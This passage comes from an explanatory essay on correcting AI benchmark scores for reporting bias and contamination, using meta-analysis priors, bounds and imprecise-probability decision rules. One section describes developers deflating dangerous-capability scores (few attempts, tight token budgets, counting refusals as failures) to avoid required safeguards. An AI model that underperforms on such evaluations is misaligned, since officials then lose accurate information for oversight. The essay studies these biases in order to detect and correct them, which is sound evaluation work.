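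The adjusted result also depends on the method used. In *Bias adjustment in meta-analysis using expert opinions*, Stone and Doi applied six methods to the same ten trials. The opinion-based methods left the ordinary random-effects result unchanged, while the two methods based on data moved it towards no effect. Stone and Doi concluded that expert opinion may not adjust enough. However, they compared the methods on only one meta-analysis, and the results changed when they used a different unadjusted model as the baseline.

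### Letting the data find the biased reports

A mixture model is meant to detect biased studies from the results alone. *A Bias-Corrected Bayesian Nonparametric Model for Combining Studies With Varying Quality* (Verde and Rosner, 2025) extends an earlier model of Verde's in which each study is biased with some probability. A biased study estimates the true effect plus a shift, and the analyst can restrict the average shift to positive values.

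One example combines 18 observational studies of whether COVID-19 patients with high blood pressure were more likely to need mechanical help with breathing. Ordinary pooling gave an odds ratio of 2.96, with a 95% interval from 2.33 to 3.76. The mixture model lowered the odds ratio to 1.98 and widened the interval to 0.52 to 3.35. The estimate fell this far because the model treated some of the high results as biased.

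In the simulations, the model recovered the true effect even when half of the studies were biased. But the simulated biases were very large. The smallest shifted the log-odds ratio by more than 2, when its true value was 1. That shift would raise a benchmark score from 70% to about 96%, which would stand out. Inflation of 5 percentage points would be much harder to detect.

A mixture model also needs some unbiased reports to compare with the biased ones. If contamination has raised every score by 5 points, the reports form a single cluster 5 points above the true value. With a prior that gives high probability to many studies being unbiased, the model would probably classify the reports in that cluster as unbiased.

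### How much the prior decides

Even with many studies, a prior on bias can determine much of the answer. Jung and Aloe analyzed 76 studies of co-teaching, only two of which had a low risk of bias. They used a mixture model that allowed only upward bias and fitted it with four priors on the share of biased studies. In the next table, the effect is the difference in achievement between co-taught and other students, in standard deviations.

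| Prior median for the share biased | Estimated share biased | Effect (95% interval) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) | 0.31 |
| 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.03 (−0.34 to 0.16) | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 (−0.40 to 0.15) | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 (−0.38 to 0.15) | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 (−0.26 to 0.14) | 0.11 |

The estimated share of biased studies follows the prior almost exactly. With the same data, a stronger prior also makes the estimate look far more certain, narrowing the width of its 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.21. The adjusted effect varies less, but all four versions remove the small benefit found in the ordinary analysis. τ falls by about half or more because the model counts real differences between studies as bias.

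A vague prior can imply implausible results, so it is not a safe default. Jung and Aloe first simulated data from their priors to see what the priors implied. When they let the size of the bias take any value from 0 to 10 and gave each study an even chance of being biased, the priors implied an average result of 2.5. The real average was 0.12. An analyst can run the same check on benchmark reports by working out what scores the chosen intervals for b and c imply. Intervals that imply scores above 100%, or typical gaps of 30 points between evaluators, are too wide.

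The ordinary random-effects model predicted results more accurately than any of the adjusted models, but this is only weak evidence against adjusting for bias. The test measures how well a model predicts results like those already observed. Those results include the bias, so a model can predict them well without separating the bias from the true effect. For benchmark scores, a model with c fixed at 0 and one with c fixed at 5 would predict new reports on the same questions equally well.

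Jung and Aloe also simulated 100 studies with a true effect of zero. The model's estimate was within 0.01 of zero under all four priors they tried, but only the strongest prior gave an interval that contained the true share of biased studies. About a quarter of the simulated studies were unbiased by design, so the model had unbiased results to compare with the biased ones.

### Where the intervals could come from

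Matched pairs can provide information about b. When a developer and an independent evaluator test the same model on the same questions, the gap between their scores is

(developer's b − evaluator's b) + (difference in setups) + (difference in chance errors)

Shared bias cancels, so matched pairs contain no information about c.

An analyst could start from the average gap of 5 points in Donahue's 194 pairs. The interval of about 2.7 to 7.3, which allows for similarity between pairs on the same benchmark, is for the average over many benchmarks. For a new benchmark, the analyst also needs to know how much the average gap varies between benchmarks. The correlation of 0.1 assumed in calculating the interval implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between benchmarks, so the average gap on a new benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 12 points.

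By that standard, the interval of 2 to 10 for the developer in the example is too narrow. Using −2 to 12 widens the bounds from 69.7–76.0 to 69.0–77.3 before subtracting c. The analyst can set a narrower interval by using pairs from similar benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, where gaps average about 1 point, an interval of 0 to 3 might be reasonable for both the developer and the partner. The bounds would then be 74.3 to 76.7 without shared bias and 69.3 to 76.7 with it, so most of the remaining uncertainty would come from c.

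Estimating c requires many fresh questions. Suppose a model scores about 75% on both an old set and a new set of equal size and difficulty. To measure the difference between the two scores to within 2.5 points either way, each set needs about 2,300 questions. GPQA Diamond has only 198. If it were the old set, chance in which questions it contains would leave an uncertainty of about 6 points either way, even if the new set were infinitely large.

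Pairing each new question with an old one would remove some of that luck, but the new version has to be equally hard. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn 600 programming problems into new variants, and scores fell by 31.2%. That drop would be a poor estimate of c, because many of the variants changed the rules, required a faster algorithm or combined several problems, all of which can make a task harder. The researchers also discarded problems that every baseline model had solved, which lowers the average score.

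Models did much better when only the story or the variable names changed. A drop on those variants would come closer to measuring memorised wording. But a model may still recognise a disguised problem and recall its solution, so the small drop doesn't prove that c is small.

If the model in question has a score on fresh questions of the right difficulty, the analyst can use that score instead of correcting the old one. An interval for c is mainly useful when only other models have scores on fresh questions. Applying their results to this model is risky because developers train on different data, as the contrast between ERNIE and DeepSeek's base model showed.

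### Would past gaps predict a new model's?

Using matched pairs this way assumes that the new report is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that before seeing the scores, the analyst has no reason to expect its bias to be larger or smaller than theirs. Welton and colleagues assume the same about a new meta-analysis and past ones. But developers can respond to a correction they know about, whereas past drug trials were finished before statisticians corrected them.

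Suppose analysts routinely subtract 5 points from developers' scores. An honest developer's scores then appear 5 points too low, and it can offset the correction by choosing a more generous setup. If average inflation rises to 8 points, the old correction leaves developers' scores 3 points too high on average. Developers could also learn which details earn a "low" rating and disclose those while still selecting the best runs.

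An analyst can test for drift by setting the interval from older pairs and checking it against newer ones. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond allows a very small version of this test. Leaving out Mistral again, the average gap was 1.15 points for the four models released in the first half of 2025 and 1.13 points for the three released in July and August. The older gaps would have predicted the newer ones well, but seven models over eight months can't rule out a change of about a point. A multiple-choice test also gives developers few settings to adjust. Nobody has used such a correction widely enough to show how developers would react to it.

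Until there is such evidence, it makes sense to set wider intervals for new models than past pairs alone would suggest, and to update the intervals as new pairs arrive. The analyst should separate pairs from before and after publishing a correction, because pooling them would hide any response to it.

### One prior or a set?

The analyst could replace the intervals with a single probability distribution for each bias. If every value in each interval is equally likely, the developer's bias has a mean of 6 points, the partner's 5, the laboratory's 0.5 and the shared bias 2.5. The laboratory gets more weight because its bias is the least uncertain. The pooled score is then 70.1, with an approximate 95% interval from 65.3 to 74.9.

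This is almost exactly the true value, but only because the biases in the example happen to average close to the middle of their intervals. If a colleague thought that biases usually lie a quarter of the way up their intervals, and kept the same spread around those lower means, the pooled score would be 72.6. Matched pairs could help settle the part of this disagreement that is about b, but not the part about c.

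A set avoids that arbitrary choice, but it counts extreme combinations of biases as much as moderate ones. The lower bound of 64.7 requires every bias to be at its maximum, and the upper bound of 76.0 requires them all to be at their minimum. If the biases are independent, both combinations are unlikely. They would be even less likely with ten doubtful reports, but the bounds would be no narrower.

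Matched pairs can inform a precise prior on b, but the evidence about c is usually too thin to support more than an interval. In the example, combining the uniform priors on b with an interval of 0 to 5 for c gives bounds of 67.6 and 72.6. The 5-point gap comes entirely from shared bias, so it shows how much a fresh set of questions could help. Raices Cruz and colleagues suggest using a precise prior as a second step after the bounds, and a benchmark analyst could take that step for b alone.

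## What can be decided from bounds?

Bounds are enough to make a decision when every prior in the set leads to the same choice. If different priors lead to different choices, the decision-maker needs more evidence or a rule for choosing without it. With benchmark scores, the decision is usually whether a model passes a threshold or which of two models is better.

### Passing a threshold

Raices Cruz and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who approves a treatment only if the probability that the effect, μ, is greater than 1 is at least 0.95. When every rituximab trial is rated unclear, this probability lies between 0.886 and 0.983. The lower bound is below 0.95, and they conclude that a finer bias analysis can be worthwhile. If the upper bound had also been below 0.95, no value of q in the set could have justified approval.

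A finer analysis might begin with the REFLEX trial, because doubt about its missing data alone lowers the probability to 0.902, whereas doubt about blinding in DANCER and SERENE lowers it only to 0.945. But better ratings could never be enough to get approval under every prior, because every possible risk-of-bias table allows q = 0.5 for all four trials, and that combination gives 0.945. The analyst would need narrower ranges for q or more trials.

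The same rule works for benchmark scores. In the earlier example with three reports, the expected score under the revised model was between 64.7 and 76.0, with a standard error of 1.6 points. For 95% certainty, the expected score must exceed the threshold by 1.645 standard errors, or 2.7 points. Under every prior, the AI model therefore passes thresholds up to 62.0 and fails thresholds above 73.3. Between those values, the result depends on how much bias the analyst assumes.

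### When a high score means danger

If a benchmark measures a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, the upper bound is the cautious one to use. The developer's incentive may also reverse, because a low score can spare it from restrictions. The developer could lower the score by allowing few attempts, setting a tight token budget or counting refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond, about 93% and 56%, show how much the treatment of refusals can change a score.

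Suppose a developer reports 40% on such a test, and an official requires extra safeguards at 50%. If the official assumes the score is inflated by 0 to 8 points, as a score used in marketing might be, the true value lies between 32 and 40 and the model doesn't need the extra safeguards. If the developer may instead have lowered the score by up to 12 points, the true value lies between 40 and 52, and the official can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. When a capability both attracts customers and triggers restrictions, the bias could go either way, and the range becomes 32 to 52.

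Contamination still raises scores, so the cautious assumption here is that there was none. The average over setups, μ, may also be the wrong target, since a determined attacker will look for the best setup. If scores vary across setups with a standard deviation of τ = 5 points, about one setup in 40 will score 10 points or more above the average.

A second evaluator who tries harder and gets 47% has shown that the model can do at least that well, unless luck or contamination raised the score. Lowering the upper bound is more difficult because it takes evidence that further effort stops helping, such as scores that level off as the token budget grows.

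### Which of two models is better?

Suppose developers report 84 for model X and 78 for model Y, and each score could be too high by 0 to 8 points. The true gap is

6 − (bias of X − bias of Y)

The difference between the biases can range from −8 to 8, so the true gap lies between −2 and 14 and either model could be better. If the biases differ by at most 4 points, however large they are, the gap lies between 2 and 10 and X is better.

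These figures don't account for chance. In the earlier example of two models answering the same questions, the gap had a standard error of 2.24 points. If the expected gap is 2 points, the probability that X is better is only 81%. For that probability to reach 95%, the expected gap must be at least 3.7 points, so the biases could differ by no more than 2.3 points.

Matched pairs provide some evidence about such limits. In Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, seven developers had reported their own scores, and the gaps between developer and independent scores differed from one another by at most 3 points. A limit of 4 points therefore seems reasonable for that benchmark, but it would be hard to defend for the mixed benchmarks in Donahue's data, where individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If those gaps were normally distributed, two chosen at random would be within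 4 points of each other only about a fifth of the time, though bias accounts for only part of that spread.

Contamination may have affected X and Y unequally, and matched pairs don't reveal whether it did. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes deliberately training models on test questions and measuring how much their accuracy rose. In the seven sets of results for its most intensive recipe, the increase on GSM8K ranged from 3.3 to 54.7 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, six of the seven increases were between 4.2 and 7.1 points, and the other was 18.8. Accidental leaks are probably much milder, but these results show that similar exposure can inflate scores by different amounts.

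Models may also differ in how familiar they are with a type of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares rankings before and after each model practices the task, using reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two math tests, before the practice, but the rankings agreed much better afterwards. On two benchmarks whose rankings already agreed, they still agreed after practice. This suggests that familiarity had helped some models more than others, though it doesn't prove that the new rankings are right. To justify a limit on the total difference in bias, an analyst would therefore want both X and Y to answer fresh questions.

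### Rules for choosing under a set of priors

If the evidence doesn't determine how the models rank, a buyer still has to choose. Troffaes, who also co-authored the 2022 method, compares several rules for such cases in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018).

- The worst-case rule, or Γ-maximin, finds each option's lowest expected value over the set and chooses the option whose lowest value is largest.
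- Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.
- E-admissibility keeps an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set.

Suppose the buyer wants the highest true score. X's true score lies between 76 and 84 and Y's between 70 and 78. The last column of the table adds model Z, which the buyer already uses and which independent tests on private questions put at 77.

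| Rule | X or Y, no limit on the difference in bias | X or Y, biases differ by at most 4 | X, Y or Z, biases of X and Y differ by at most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | X | X | Z |
| Interval dominance | Either | Either | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | Either | X | X or Z |

In the middle column, interval dominance keeps Y although X is better under every prior, because it compares only their separate ranges, which the limit on the difference in bias doesn't change. Readers who check only whether intervals on a leaderboard overlap make the same mistake. But interval dominance is quicker to calculate. For n options it needs 2n expected values, while checking every pair needs n² − n, so 100 models would take 200 calculations instead of 9,900. Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter.

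The worst-case rule selects Z because its lower bound is 77 and X's is 76, although X could score as high as 84. The rule can even select an option that is not best under any prior in the set. In an example from Troffaes, the probability that a coin lands heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 on either side, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, a third pays 4 on heads only, and a fourth pays 4 on tails only. The worst-case rule selects the sure 2.35, because each of the other bets could have an expected value of 2.28 or less. But whatever the coin's true probability, at least one of those three bets has an expected value of at least 2.4, so E-admissibility rules out the sure bet.

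If all developers' scores have the same bias interval, the worst-case rule subtracts the same amount from each and preserves the reported order, so a developer that inflates its score still gains. But the rule also rewards outside testing. If an independent run narrowed Y's bias interval to between 0 and 1 point without changing its score, Y's lowest value would be 77, and the rule would choose Y over X.

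Troffaes recommends no single rule for every purpose. Under interval dominance or E-admissibility, narrowing the set of priors can remove options from the list of those kept but never add any. The worst-case rule usually picks one option even when the decision-maker knows nothing, so its choice doesn't show how good the evidence is. The rule suits decisions in which a bad outcome matters far more than a missed opportunity, such as whether to release a model that might help with cyberattacks.

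### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Wide bounds can still settle a decision if the threshold lies outside them. Medical researchers can check this without estimating the biases. In *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta-analysis*, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017) calculate how large a bias would have to be to change which treatment looks best. They divide the best treatment's lead by the suspect study's influence on that lead. In random-effects models, they simplify the calculation by holding τ fixed.

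The three benchmark reports had a plain average of 76.7. Suppose a buyer requires at least 74. Each report has a third of the weight, so a single report would have to be 8 points too high (2.67 ÷ ⅓) for correcting it to lower the average to 74. The illustrative bias intervals include an error that large for the developer and the partner company, but not for the laboratory, whose bias was at most 1 point. An analyst should therefore look harder at those two reports. Contamination that inflated all three scores would need to add only 2.7 points to each, because a shared bias shifts the average by its full amount.

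A conference abstract, *Sensitivity of Treatment Decisions to Bias Adjustment in Network Meta-Analysis*, applies the approach to published guidelines from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments. Most recommendations withstood plausible bias in all but a small share of the studies or treatment comparisons. In large networks with many trials, almost no plausible bias would have changed them. Benchmark analysts, however, usually have only one or a few reports, often on the same questions.

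Bounds can also be wide because the analyst refused to rule anything out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. Suppose an analyst allows any probability from 0 to 1 that a model was trained on a benchmark. The model then scores lower on fresh questions, a drop that is four times as likely if it was trained on the benchmark as if it was not. The range stays at 0 to 1, because no evidence can move a prior of exactly 0 or 1. If the range had started at 0.1 to 0.9, the same drop would have moved it to 0.31 to 0.97. An analyst who wants to learn from evidence must exclude some extreme priors.

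### Can more evidence widen the bounds?

New evidence can widen a set of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect called dilation. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) give the example of a trial in which a fair draw assigns treatment I to one of two patients, Oreta and Tang, and treatment II to the other. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta improves more is 1/2, by symmetry. Once the draw is known, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better or how the patients respond.

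Something similar happens with anonymous AI models. Suppose a website chooses one of two models by a coin flip, and a buyer has no idea which is better. The probability that the chosen model is the better one is 1/2. If the website then reveals the model's name, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so the buyer is less certain after learning something true.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that free evidence can lead to a worse decision when probabilities are known only within bounds. Two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black, but their division between the urns is unknown. A coin flip selects the urn from which a marble is drawn. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, so its expected value is 1. A gambler who learns which urn was selected before betting can say only that the expected value is between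 −1 and 3. Under the worst-case rule, which judges a bet by its lowest possible expected value, the gambler would then refuse the bet and get 0. A gambler who foresaw this would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it was. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision made with a single prior.

Bradley and Steele conclude that a decision rule should never *require* anyone to pay to avoid evidence. They prove that a permissive rule, which rejects only dominated options, meets this standard, although it may allow such a payment. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, reply to the broader criticism by showing that effects like dilation also arise in other theories of rational belief. Gong and Meng point out that whether a set of probabilities widens can depend on which of several methods is used to update it.

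Pooling can widen bounds in a similar way, as it did when the developer's and partner's reports were added to the laboratory's. With equal weights and the same bias intervals, the bounds would have widened by the same amount whatever scores the developer and partner had reported. An analyst can therefore decide before reading the scores whether to include the extra reports.

### Why not let a single prior choose?

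A single prior on bias always ranks the options, except for exact ties. If the biases of X and Y are independent and every value from 0 to 8 points is equally likely, the bias of X exceeds that of Y by more than 6 points 3% of the time. So, ignoring chance error, X is better with 97% probability, which would satisfy the 95% rule.

But suppose each developer is equally likely to have been careful, with no bias, or careless, with a bias of 8 points. Y is then better whenever X's developer was careless and Y's was careful, which happens with probability 1/4. The probability that X is better therefore falls from 97% to 75%, although the average bias is still 4 points for both models. If nobody knows which description of the bias is closer to the truth, the 97% figure mostly reflects the analyst's choice of prior.

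*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have a single probability for everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But if the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, each bet has an expected value between −10 and 15, and many decision rules allow a person to refuse each bet when it is offered, which gives up the guaranteed profit.

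In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Other philosophers found a rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The example still gives buyers a reason to consider linked decisions together, because a bias that hurts one purchase may help another.

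Someone who has to act can also use E-admissibility to list the options and the worst-case rule to choose among them. For X and Y with no limit on the difference in bias, this gives X, as the single prior does. But the buyer would know the choice came from caution and would not report 97% certainty.

### Which evidence should come next?

How much new evidence helps depends on which source of bias keeps the decision open. For models X and Y, suppose that setups and selective reporting contribute up to 5 of the 8 points of possible bias, and contamination contributes up to 3. A laboratory that runs both models under one neutral setup removes the bias from setups and selective reporting. Fresh questions remove the bias from contamination, but if the developers run them, the other bias may remain. The next table ignores chance and assumes that developers would be as biased on fresh questions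 as on old ones.

| Evidence | Possible measured gap | Remaining uncertainty | X leads for certain if the measured gap exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rerun, old questions | 1 to 11 | ±3 | 3 |
| Developers' run, fresh questions | 3 to 9 | ±5 | 5 |
| Independent run, fresh questions | −2 to 14 | None | 0 |

If an independent rerun on the old questions costs the same as a run on fresh ones, it is better to buy the rerun first, because most of its possible results would settle the ranking. If the rerun still shows a gap of 6 points, the true gap is between 3 and 9, and the buyer can stop there. If it shows a gap of 2, the true gap is between −1 and 5, and only fresh questions can settle the ranking.

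The priorities change if contamination could account for 6 of the 8 points. A rerun would then show a gap between 4 and 8 points with an uncertainty of ±6, so it might well not settle which model is ahead. Fresh questions run by the developers would leave an uncertainty of only ±2. They could show a gap anywhere from 0 to 12 points, and any result above 2 would put X ahead.

Chance error raises all these requirements. With 198 fresh questions and the standard error used earlier, even an independent run would need to show a gap of 3.7 points for 95% certainty. If the buyer would choose X whatever the result, perhaps because Y costs far more, the new test has no value for this decision.
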